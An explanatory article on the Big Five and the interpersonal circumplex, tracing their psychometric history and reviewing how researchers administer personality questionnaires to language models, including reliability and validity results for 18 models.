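# The Big Five and the Interpersonal Circumplex as Descriptions of Language Model Behaviour

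## What are the Big Five and the interpersonal circumplex?

The Big Five and the interpersonal circumplex are frameworks that psychologists use to describe human personality. The Big Five groups the many ways people differ into five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The interpersonal circumplex covers only how a person behaves towards other people, which it represents as a circle with two axes: warmth, from cold to friendly, and dominance, from submissive to assertive. Both are based on decades of studies in which people rated themselves and one another.

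Researchers now apply both frameworks to language models. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adds a small component to existing models so that they write like a person with chosen Big Five scores. The system in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) scores messages for dominance and warmth. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes the circumplex as a coordinate system for setting the personality of AI negotiators. Researchers have tested the Big Five on language models far more than the circumplex.

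A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. A persona is a character that someone tells or trains a model to play, such as a grumpy shopkeeper. The default assistant is the character a post-trained model plays when nobody has asked for another. Because one model can play many characters, anyone who calls a model "extraverted" has to specify whether they mean the base model, the default assistant or another persona.

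### From the dictionary to five factors

For much of the twentieth century, personality psychologists had no shared vocabulary. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, recall that some scales shared a name but measured different things, and that others measured nearly the same thing under different names. At Berkeley alone, some researchers described personality with 2 concepts and others with 20. The Big Five came from an attempt to draw a vocabulary from ordinary language instead of inventing one.

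The idea behind that attempt is the lexical hypothesis, which holds that languages develop single words for the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with each other. If people often need to know whether a neighbour will return a borrowed ladder, their language will probably acquire a word like "reliable". Goldberg, in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, traces the hypothesis to Francis Galton, who in 1884 used a dictionary to estimate how many English words describe character and noticed how much their meanings overlap. The hypothesis concerns what speakers notice and talk about. It doesn't explain what makes one person more reliable than another, so a taxonomy based on it describes personality but needs a separate theory to explain it.

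In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and listed every term that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They collected 17,953, according to Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, which drew on this history to find a vocabulary for voice assistants. Allport and Odbert sorted the terms into stable traits (sociable, aggressive), passing states and activities (afraid, rejoicing), judgements of worth (excellent, irritating), and a remainder of physical features, talents and doubtful cases. About 4,500 terms were stable traits, and most later work started from these, although John and colleagues note that the borders between the groups are fuzzy.

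A list of 4,500 trait words was too long for people to rate each other on, so in the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut it to 35 variables by merging words of similar meaning. He had little choice, because researchers had no computers and had to calculate every correlation on adding machines.

Cattell then used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many ratings by a few underlying dimensions. The method begins with people rating people. Two adjectives correlate when those who get high ratings on one tend to get high ratings on the other, and the coefficient runs from −1 to 1. *Big-Five Model* (2023) gives an example from the early rating studies: acquaintances who found a person talkative also tended to find that person enthusiastic. Thirty-five variables produce 595 such correlations, too many for anyone to take in by eye. Factor analysis replaces them with a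 handful of factors and a table of loadings, where a loading measures how closely a variable follows a factor. If the factors do not correlate with one another, the correlation between two variables i and j should come out as

r(i, j) = λ(i, 1) × λ(j, 1) + λ(i, 2) × λ(j, 2) + …

where λ(i, 1) is the loading of variable i on the first factor, and so on. Suppose "talkative" loads 0.8 on a factor, "enthusiastic" loads 0.7 on it, and neither loads on anything else. Their correlation should then be about 0.56. The analyst keeps as many factors as it takes to reproduce the correlations reasonably well, and names each factor after the words that load on it most.

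In factor analysis, the analyst must choose how many factors to keep and where to put the axes. Rotating all the factors together changes their loadings but reproduces the correlations equally well. This is why the Big Five and the circumplex can cover some of the same behaviour with different axes.

Researchers argued for decades about the number of factors. Cattell believed he had found about a dozen, but others who analysed his variables kept finding five. Donald Fiske found five in 1949 using 22 of the variables, and they were much the same whether the ratings came from the people themselves, their peers or psychological staff. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, reanalysed eight samples in 1961 and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". John Digman's case may be the most persuasive, because he had argued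 for at least ten factors and wanted a different answer. In 1978, while preparing some classic data sets for a course, he found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies. According to Goldberg, he also found that results from different studies matched strikingly well when he extracted five factors, but not when he extracted six or more.

All of these studies drew on Cattell's list, though, so a quirk in his selection of words could have produced the five factors. Warren Norman suspected this and expected a fair sample of the language to reveal further dimensions. He built a much larger collection of trait words and sorted it into 75 categories of meaning. In a 1990 paper, Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested Norman's idea by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, scoring the 75 categories as scales and factor-analysing the correlations between them.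 The first five factors were the familiar ones. They appeared under several methods of extraction and rotation, and changed little when Goldberg kept more than five.

Goldberg then repeated the exercise without Norman's categories. He took 475 very common adjectives, grouped them into 131 clusters of near-synonyms, and collected both self-ratings and peer ratings. The two kinds of rating gave almost indistinguishable structures. So Norman's conjecture was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, at least for English. Early studies in Dutch and German also found five replicable factors, though the fifth varied somewhat, and in Dutch it was closer to unconventionality and rebelliousness.

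In 1992 Goldberg chose 100 adjectives as markers for the five factors. Each factor has 20 markers, ten for each end, and people rate how accurately each word describes them on a scale from 1 to 9. UBC Sauder's *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)* lists "systematic" as a sample marker for conscientiousness and "kind" for agreeableness. Goldberg chose only words that pointed clearly to a single factor, so the scales overlap little, but this also makes personality look tidier than it is. *A facet atlas*, a study of the narrower scales that psychologists use under the five factors, found that 59 percent of these scales blend two or more factors.

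### The five factors and what a score means

The table gives each factor with adjectives for its two ends, mostly from the contrasts that Goldberg draws.

| Factor | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious, creative | shallow, imperceptive |
| Conscientiousness | organised, thorough, reliable | careless, negligent, unreliable |
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, active | silent, passive, reserved |
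| Agreeableness | kind, trusting, warm | hostile, selfish, distrustful |
| Neuroticism | nervous, moody, temperamental | calm, not easily upset |

Goldberg introduced the name "Big Five" in 1981 to stress how broad the factors are. Each factor summarises many narrower characteristics, and no one in this tradition claims that people have only five traits. Two people with the same extraversion score can behave quite differently, with one being talkative and the other energetic but less talkative.

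Psychologists agree less about the fifth factor than about the others. Tupes and Christal called it Culture, Goldberg prefers Intellect, and Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who worked from questionnaires, call it Openness to Experience. The name Culture came about by accident, because Cattell had left most of the words about intellect out of his list and used an intelligence test instead, then dropped the test from his later studies. The words that might have defined the factor were therefore missing. Goldberg calls the continuing disagreement "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". The fourth factor causes less trouble, though some questionnaires score it as neuroticism and others, in the opposite direction, as emotional stability.

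Goldberg, who for years preferred a rival three-factor model, also made a deeper complaint, that every factor except extraversion has a good end and a bad end. Most people would rather be reliable than negligent, and kind rather than hostile, so a rating on these factors both describes and judges a person. The rival model, by Dean Peabody, separated description from judgement by comparing words such as "thrifty" and "stingy", which describe similar conduct but judge it differently. Goldberg found Peabody's model more elegant but eventually accepted the Big Five because some version of the five factors kept appearing in his data.

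A trait score gives a position relative to other people. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations from the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the person's raw score, μ is the comparison group's average and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores spread. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a person with z = 1 on extraversion is more extraverted than about 84 percent of the group. Vu and colleagues use these z scores as inputs. To get text that reads like a very extraverted person's, they set extraversion to +3 and the other four traits to 0, the average.

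A score therefore has no meaning without a comparison group. Some questionnaires specify the group in their instructions. Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, asked people to describe themselves in relation to others they know of the same gender and roughly the same age. For the same reason, the five factors summarise differences between people. No amount of data about a single person at a single time could have produced them, because a correlation between "talkative" and "enthusiastic" requires data from many people, some more talkative than others.

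### Items, ratings, reliability and validity

A questionnaire consists of items, which are statements such as "I am the life of the party" that the respondent rates on a scale, often from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Agreement with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. "I don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed for extraversion, so the scorer converts a rating of x on a five-point scale into 6 − x before averaging. Without some reverse-keyed items, a respondent who agrees with everything would score as an extravert.

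A self-report is a subject's rating of itself, which for a language model means its ratings of itself on a questionnaire. An observer rating is made by someone else, and a model's observer can be a person or another model. Fiske and Goldberg both found that the two sources yield the same five factors in humans. That finding describes how ratings on different adjectives correlate across a large group, so one person's self-rating may still differ from what others think of them. Völkel and colleagues mention a familiar reason for such differences: people shade their answers towards what is socially desirable.

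Reliability is how consistently a test measures whatever it measures, and validity is whether it measures the trait it is named for. A test of "honesty" that actually measures talkativeness could give the same result every week, which would make it reliable but invalid. An unreliable test cannot be valid, because a test that mostly records noise cannot track anything well. Acton and Revelle (2002) state in *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria* that the square root of a scale's reliability is the upper limit on its validity.

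Markey and Markey's questionnaire has 32 items, four for each of the eight segments of the circumplex. In their first sample, the four-item scales had an average reliability of 0.64, so such a scale can correlate at most about 0.80 with anything else. When they combined all eight scales into one score for warmth and one for dominance, reliability rose to about 0.85 and the maximum correlation to 0.92. To test validity, they compared the results with those from an older, longer questionnaire of the circumplex. The two warmth scores correlated at 0.82 and the two dominance scores at 0.75. The questionnaires agree well, but both are self-reports, so their agreement cannot show that either one matches how a person behaves.

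### The circle of social behaviour

The circumplex has a clinical origin. According to *An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour*, the American psychoanalyst Harry Stack Sullivan was drawing interactions between two people as circular diagrams in the 1940s. After his death, a research group at the Kaiser Foundation that included Timothy Leary turned his ideas into something psychologists could measure. Sullivan and Leary thought that people act towards each other in ways that protect their self-esteem and keep anxiety away, and that each person develops habits of doing so, which Leary called interpersonal reflexes.

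In his 1957 book, Leary arranged interpersonal behaviours around two axes that he considered independent, with dominance running vertically and affection, or nurturance, running horizontally. Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997) list his eight segments, which are spaced 45 degrees apart. They start with "managerial-autocratic" at twelve o'clock and run counterclockwise through "competitive-narcissistic" and "aggressive-sadistic", ending with "responsible-hypernormal". The names reflect the model's clinical origins. Within each segment, the items in the accompanying checklist ranged from healthy to excessive, for example from "helpful" to "spoils people with kindness".

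*An Examination of the Leary Circumplex through the Interpersonal Check List* (1986) tested the checklist on 1,016 undergraduates and found that it did not measure the circle very well. Leary had described 16 interpersonal styles, but only the eight broader scales, which each combine two styles, were internally consistent. The checklist's coverage also had significant gaps.

By then Jerry Wiggins had rebuilt the circle from a different source, the pool of adjectives that Goldberg had assembled by 1977, as Yik (2010) reports in *Affect and interpersonal behaviors*. The modern circumplex and Goldberg's Big Five therefore draw on the same stock of English trait words. Wiggins published his Interpersonal Adjective Scales in 1979 with 128 adjectives, and he and his colleagues cut them to 64 in 1988. His scheme divides the circle into eight 45-degree octants, which psychologists identify by pairs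 of letters. The angles run counterclockwise from pure warmth at 0°. The sample items come from Markey and Markey, who replaced Wiggins's harder adjectives ("ironhearted", "unsparkling") with short phrases.

| Octant | Wiggins's name | Centre | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM | Warm-Agreeable | 0° | Reassure others |
| NO | Gregarious-Extraverted | 45° | Start conversations |
| PA | Assured-Dominant | 90° | Demand to be the center of interest |
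| BC | Arrogant-Calculating | 135° | Cut others to pieces |
| DE | Cold-Hearted | 180° | Don't fall for sob stories |
| FG | Aloof-Introverted | 225° | Am quiet around strangers |
| HI | Unassured-Submissive | 270° | Speak softly |
| JK | Unassuming-Ingenuous | 315° | Think of others first |

Many psychologists call the warmth axis "communion" or "affiliation" and the dominance axis "agency". Some divide the circle more coarsely. *Distant and Distressed*, for example, uses four quadrants, from warm-dominant (0° to 90°) to warm-submissive (270° to 360°). A person's angle gives the kind of behaviour and their distance from the centre gives its strength, so someone near the centre has no marked interpersonal style.

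A circumplex has two axes, but its variables must also form a circle. Acton and Revelle contrast this with simple structure, in which each variable belongs to only one factor. The Big Five markers are meant to have simple structure. In a perfect circumplex, the variables are all the same distance from the centre and evenly spaced around the circle, and no position of the axes is better than any other. Gregariousness can therefore be described as a blend of warmth and dominance, but a psychologist could equally use gregariousness as an axis and describe warmth as a blend.

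The claim also predicts that neighbouring octants correlate positively, octants at right angles do not correlate, and opposite octants correlate negatively. In one of Markey and Markey's samples, the assured-dominant scale correlated at 0.42 with the neighbouring gregarious-extraverted scale, at 0.01 with the warm-agreeable scale at a right angle to it, and at −0.64 with the opposite unassured-submissive scale. The geometry implies 288 predictions about which of two correlations should be larger, and 287 of them held in that sample.

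For a long time researchers judged whether scales formed a circle by plotting them and looking, which Acton and Revelle call the eyeball test. The psychologist Michael Gurtman helped make the testing more rigorous. He treated the circle as a map on which researchers can place any other interpersonal measure by its correlations with the axes. In 2000 he and Aaron Pincus applied a formal criterion to Wiggins's adjectives and found that the axes were equal in length but slightly unevenly spaced, with departures from a perfect circle too small to matter in practice. Acton and Revelle later applied six criteria to five questionnaires, some about traits and others about interpersonal problems or goals, and found a circular structure in all five. The evidence for the circle in human self-reports is therefore good.

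### Complementarity

The circumplex tradition includes a theory of what happens between two people. Complementarity is the prediction that warmth invites warmth, while dominance invites submission and submission invites dominance. Someone who gives friendly advice tends to get a friendly and compliant answer, and someone who hangs back tends to find the other person taking charge. As *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions* puts the principle, each behaviour has a counterpart with a similar amount of communion and the opposite amount of agency. In coordinates:

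(warmth, dominance) → (warmth, −dominance)

On the circle, this is a reflection across the horizontal axis. Gregarious behaviour at 45° invites unassuming behaviour at 315°, and arrogance at 135° invites aloof withdrawal at 225°. Pure warmth and pure coldness each invite more of the same.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the evidence for the circle. Horowitz, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *How Interpersonal Motives Clarify the Meaning of Interpersonal Behavior*, write that many studies have disconfirmed some of the circumplex models' predictions. In their revised model, a behaviour invites a reaction but does not evoke it. Someone who gives advice may hope the listener will comply, but the listener can refuse. This revision explains many of the counterexamples, but it makes the theory harder to test from behaviour alone, because researchers now need to know what reaction the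 first person wanted.

Horowitz and colleagues also put indifference at the cold end of the warmth axis, where older models put hostility, because they think indifference is the opposite of connection. The items in Markey and Markey's questionnaire fit this view rather well. Those for the cold-hearted octant describe a lack of interest ("Am not interested in other people's problems"), while the open attacks ("Snap at people") are in the neighbouring octant, which combines coldness with dominance. An observer who rates a reply as cold could mean that it is indifferent or that it is hostile.

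### How the two frameworks fit together

Goldberg lists assertiveness under extraversion and warmth under agreeableness, which suggests that the two models overlap. John and colleagues likewise match dominance with extraversion and warmth with agreeableness. The match is loose, because extraverts tend to be warm as well as assertive, and agreeable people tend to be accommodating as well as warm. Extraversion and agreeableness lie in nearly the same plane as dominance and warmth, but their axes are at a different angle.

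Vu and colleagues needed that angle in order to generate text for different parts of the circle with a model that accepts only Big Five scores. They set it at 22.5 degrees, half an octant, and print this conversion, with α for the angle:

extraversion = cos α × warmth − sin α × dominance

agreeableness = sin α × warmth + cos α × dominance

The signs are wrong for these labels. For α = 22.5° the cosine is about 0.92 and the sine about 0.38. Take a person one standard deviation above average in dominance and average in warmth. The printed equations give that person an extraversion of −0.38 and an agreeableness of +0.92, which would make a domineering person a kindly introvert. Everything else known about the two frameworks points the other way. Exchanging the two trait names repairs the conversion:

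extraversion = sin α × warmth + cos α × dominance

agreeableness = cos α × warmth − sin α × dominance

Extraversion now rises with dominance and agreeableness falls with it, so the same person comes out at +0.92 and −0.38. To go in the other direction, the equations are

warmth = sin α × extraversion + cos α × agreeableness

dominance = cos α × extraversion − sin α × agreeableness

The published version of *PsychAdapter* has the same equations as the earlier one. Vu and colleagues judged that the text they generated around the circle agreed with theory, so the error may be only in the printed formula, but anyone who copies that formula will get the wrong personality.

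The angle between the two frameworks is also open to question. Markey and Markey measured it in 481 adults who had completed both the circumplex items and a 240-item Big Five questionnaire. On the circumplex, warmth is at 0° and dominance is at 90°. Extraversion correlated at 0.54 with warmth and 0.51 with dominance, which puts it at 43° (the angle whose tangent is 0.51 / 0.54), near the centre of the gregarious-extraverted octant. Agreeableness correlated at 0.48 with warmth and −0.44 with dominance, which puts it at 317°, in the unassuming-ingenuous octant. In these data, extraversion and agreeableness are therefore rotated about 45° from dominance and warmth, twice the angle Vu and colleagues assumed. Markey and Markey cite earlier research that put the angle between 45° and 60°.

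The next table shows how the choice affects three positions on the circle, all one standard deviation from the centre. Each cell gives extraversion first and agreeableness second.

| Position | Equations as printed, 22.5° | Trait names exchanged, 22.5° | Trait names exchanged, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, average warmth (90°) | −0.38, +0.92 | +0.92, −0.38 | +0.71, −0.71 |
| Warm, average dominance (0°) | +0.92, +0.38 | +0.38, +0.92 | +0.71, +0.71 |
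| Warm and dominant (45°) | +0.38, +0.92 | +0.92, +0.38 | +1.00, 0.00 |

With a rotation of 22.5 degrees, a dominant person is mainly extraverted and slightly low in agreeableness, while with 45 degrees the same person is as disagreeable as extraverted. A 45-degree rotation also means that raising agreeableness while holding extraversion constant makes someone warmer and more submissive in equal measure. Markey and Markey's angle is based on measurements and seems the safer default for people. Human samples can't establish whether the same angle applies to a language model's text.

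Rotating scores from one framework to the other loses some information because the two pairs of traits do not lie entirely in the same plane. Markey and Markey measured how strongly each trait belongs to the circle by taking the square root of the sum of its squared correlations with warmth and dominance. This length was 0.74 for extraversion and 0.65 for agreeableness. The squares of these lengths are about 0.55 and 0.42, so warmth and dominance together account for a little over half of the variation in extraversion scores and about two fifths of the variation in agreeableness scores. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error. The rest is presumably content that has little to do with how one person treats another, such as the activity level that Goldberg counts under extraversion.

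The other three factors are only weakly represented on the circle. In the same data, openness and neuroticism each had a length of 0.21, and conscientiousness had 0.08. Wiggins and his colleagues deliberately removed words that tapped conscientiousness when they shortened the adjective scales in 1988. Two people, or two chatbots, can thus occupy the same point on the circle even if one is far more careful than the other. In 1990, Paul Trapnell and Wiggins added separate adjective scales for the three missing factors. The scoring system in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* allows a similar extension, since a designer can add to or replace its example axes of dominance and warmth.

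## How is a personality questionnaire given to a language model?

Many studies that give human questionnaires to language models build on or dispute a procedure from a team at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 18 models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

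### One prompt per item

Serapio-García and colleagues write a separate prompt for every item, whereas a person reads a questionnaire's instructions once and works down the page. Each prompt opens with a preamble, which contains an instruction to answer in keeping with a short biography and a phrase that introduces the item, such as "Thinking about the statement". The item comes next, and then the answer scale with the meaning of each number.

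In one of their prompts, paraphrased here, the model must respond in a way that fits somebody whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli, who has never met their father, whose mother works at a bank and who works in an animal shelter. It must then evaluate the statement "I value cooperation over competition" and rate how accurately this describes "you", from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The prompt ends with a colon, after which the model should give the number.

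A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers and recorded the most likely one. If "4" had a probability of 0.55 and "5" had 0.25, they recorded a 4. They could read these probabilities directly for Google's PaLM models. For the other models, they used software that restricts the output to the permitted answers. With either method, the model could not output a refusal or an objection that an item did not apply to it. After reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items, the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5 for each trait.

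Because each item has its own prompt, the answer to one item cannot influence the answer to another. This removes the effect of item order and avoids very long prompts, which models handle less well. It may also make the test harder to recognise, since a single item offers fewer clues than a page of them. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) notes that models lean towards socially desirable answers once they infer that they are taking a personality test. However, the method is less realistic, because a chatbot in ordinary use can see its earlier replies.

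### 1,250 simulated respondents

Reliability and validity are calculated from variation in answers, but a model that always receives the same prompt and returns its most likely answer produces no variation. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the prompt by combining 50 biographies from PersonaChat, an existing collection of dialogues, with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale. Each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) acts as a simulated respondent that completes every questionnaire. The questionnaires have 419 items in total, so each model gives 523,750 answers.

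Most of the biographies are about jobs, pets, food and family, but some reveal a trait. One character is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, and another says they are organised enough that people notice. Some of the 50 biographies also describe the same character. Two are about a widow who wants to be a famous photographer, and two are about an East Asian man called Tom who watches what he eats and likes pizza. Each biography appears 25 times with slightly different wording around the item, so the sample is more like 50 people questioned 25 times each than 1,250 different people. The researchers concede that this variation is not random enough for a conventional factor analysis.

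### The tests of reliability and validity

Cronbach's alpha is the most widely used measure of whether the items of a scale hang together. For a scale of k items it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. Alpha can fall below 0 when high scores on some items tend to go with low scores on others.

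Alpha rises with the length of the scale, which matters here. When all items have the same variance and correlate at r on average, the formula reduces to

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items, 60 for each trait. With 60 items, an average correlation of only 0.2 between items gives an alpha of 0.94. With nine items, roughly what the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) has per trait, the same correlation gives 0.69. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also calculated Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega, and accepted a scale only if all three indices reached 0.70. This precaution was useful for the base model PaLM 62B, which had an omega of about 1.00 on every trait but alphas that ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

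To test validity, the researchers first checked whether the two questionnaires agree. A simulated respondent who scores high on extraversion in the IPIP-NEO should also score high on it in the BFI, and the researchers wanted matching scales to have a correlation of at least 0.60 across the 1,250 respondents. They also required matching scales to correlate more strongly than non-matching ones, by at least 0.40 on average, because a model that merely played some characters as pleasant and others as unpleasant would produce high correlations between all the scales. For GPT-4o, matching scales correlated at 0.90 and non-matching scales at 0.42, a gap of 0.48.

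Lastly, they compared the trait scores with 11 outside measures: two of emotion, four of aggression, three of personal values and two of creativity. Research on humans predicts the direction of each correlation. Agreeable people report less aggression, for example, and conscientious people put more weight on achievement, conformity and security. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with those three values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59.

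These 11 measures are "outside" only in a limited sense, because they are also questionnaires and the same model answers them while playing the same characters. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they also compared questionnaire scores with social media posts that models wrote under prompts designed to shape their traits.

### What the 18 models did

The models are now old, and the newest dates from August 2024. They are PaLM and its post-trained Flan-PaLM versions, Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Six are base models and twelve have had post-training. The table shows a selection, with the number of parameters in billions (B) where the name includes it. It gives the lowest and highest alphas among the five IPIP-NEO scales. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the columns beside them.

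| Model | Alpha | Matching scales | Non-matching scales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
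| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Post-training made the largest difference. All six base models failed, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, while Llama 2-Chat of the same size had alphas of 0.81 to 0.93. Among post-trained models, larger ones generally did better.

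GPT-3.5 Turbo's questionnaire scores are reliable, but their validity is doubtful. Its alphas are excellent and its scores on the two questionnaires agree, but its scales for different traits correlate so strongly that it misses the required gap by a wide margin. Two other models are borderline because Serapio-García and colleagues report two values for each model's gap. Llama 2-Chat 70B has a gap of 0.39 in their summary and 0.42 in their detailed results, and GPT-4o mini has 0.38 and 0.43. Even the models that pass have correlations of around 0.4 between scales for different traits, although the researchers describe these traits as only weakly correlated in humans.

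The researchers ran a factor analysis, though their sample called for caution. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 percent of the items loaded on the same factor as they do in humans. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 percent did, even though the model's reliability was mostly excellent.

The researchers suspect that post-training and size help because the abilities that let a model follow instructions and understand language also let it imitate a personality consistently. That seems plausible, and it suggests that the procedure partly measures how well a model can read a biography and answer consistently with it. High reliability can also come from response bias, which *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) identifies as its main source.

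### Other ways of asking

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, had 25 open models answer the questions in one continuing conversation, and repeated this with 250 random question orders. They set the models to always pick the most likely word, so only the order could change the answers. Answers to the same question still varied, with a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Compared with asking each question alone, keeping the earlier questions and answers in view made models under 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. Having models reason in writing before answering generally increased the variation. Rewriting the items to suit a chatbot ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not reduce it.

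Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared fresh conversations with continuing ones, and prompts with a persona to prompts without one, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When they asked the questions without a persona, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at settings that make a model's output more random. To get some variation without personas, they had to fix the first answer at one of the five options and have the model answer the other 59 items.

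In a third format, the model chooses what to do in a given situation instead of describing itself. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions of this kind. They started from the 44 items of the BFI and 27 items about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, and then to write five scenarios for each with the help of a large database of everyday situations. Each scenario has four possible answers, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it.

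One example begins with the item "I'm outgoing and sociable", which becomes a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. In the scenario built from it, a user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Advice to start solo walks or a quiet new hobby counts as low extraversion, and advice to keep the walks social or invite a friend to a mindfulness class counts as high. As in the Serapio-García procedure, the score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, here averaged over two orders of presentation.

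The format greatly reduces refusals. Across eight mostly small models, Lee and colleagues found that the models refused 53.9 percent of BFI items when they could write freely, against 3.1 percent of TRAIT questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 62.0 percent of the answers on the BFI and 33.5 percent on TRAIT, but paraphrasing the question changed about a quarter of the answers on both. Two psychologists judged whether options were high or low on the trait, and agreed with the intended key 97.5 percent of the time on a sample of 200. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) uses TRAIT to study Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

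TRAIT and the questionnaires can give opposite results. On TRAIT, an assistant trained from Llama 2 7B scored 22.9 points lower on extraversion than the base model, on a scale of 0 to 100, and 8.2 points lower on openness. In the questionnaire data of Serapio-García and colleagues, the post-trained versions of Llama 2 scored higher than the base versions on both traits. The comparison isn't clean, because the post-training was different and a base model's questionnaire answers are close to noise. But the question format probably matters too. If somebody complains that company has spoiled their peaceful walks, any sensible adviser might suggest walking alone, whether or not the adviser is extraverted.

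### Personas, runs and models

Personality statistics describe differences within a group, so a researcher who tests language models has to decide what the group consists of. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws an individual. They find that earlier studies had treated models both ways. A researcher can also compare several models, as psychologists compare people.

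| What varies | What stays fixed | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | The model | Whether the model keeps its characters distinct and each one coherent |
| The run | The model and the persona | Whether the same character would give the same answers again |
| The model | The persona and the questions | Whether one model differs from another |

Evidence about one row is a poor guide to the others. Personas, for instance, account for much more of the variation in answers than repeated runs do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) simulated 30 real survey respondents with 31 models, 20 times each. On one item, the standard deviation averaged 0.21 points across repeated answers by the same simulated respondent, and was 0.55 between the averages of different simulated respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5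 Flash the profiles of 14,000 Europeans and asked 15 questions about their attitudes. The profile explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's, and repeating the question added very little variation. Both studies used attitude surveys, not personality tests, but they show how strongly a description in the prompt can determine the answers. A researcher who varies the persona will find plenty of orderly variation, but much of it will come from the prompt.

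The variation between runs depends on what the researcher changes. Tosato and colleagues found that reordering the questions caused instability. *Personality testing of large language models* instead repeated its tests over time and found limited stability.

Comparing models requires a way to separate real differences from noise. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality, five times each, and split every rating into parts:

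rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + remainder

The "word" part is what all the models agree on, and the "model" part is one model's general habit of rating high or low. The combined part is how one model's rating of a particular word differs from the other models' ratings, after allowing for that habit. It accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce. Models therefore differ from one another in stable ways, though word ratings can't show whether the differences follow the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that personality scores also differ systematically between models, but that this doesn't give the scores the meaning they have in humans.

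The Serapio-García results belong in the first row of the table, because all 1,250 prompts contain a biography and the default assistant never takes the test. The statistics also don't depend on how high the scores are. If every simulated respondent scored half a point higher on extraversion, alpha, the agreement between questionnaires and the gap would all stay the same, so a model could pass every test whether its characters were mostly sociable or mostly withdrawn. Passing shows that a model can play a shy character as consistently shy and an outgoing one as consistently outgoing, but it tells us little about the default assistant.

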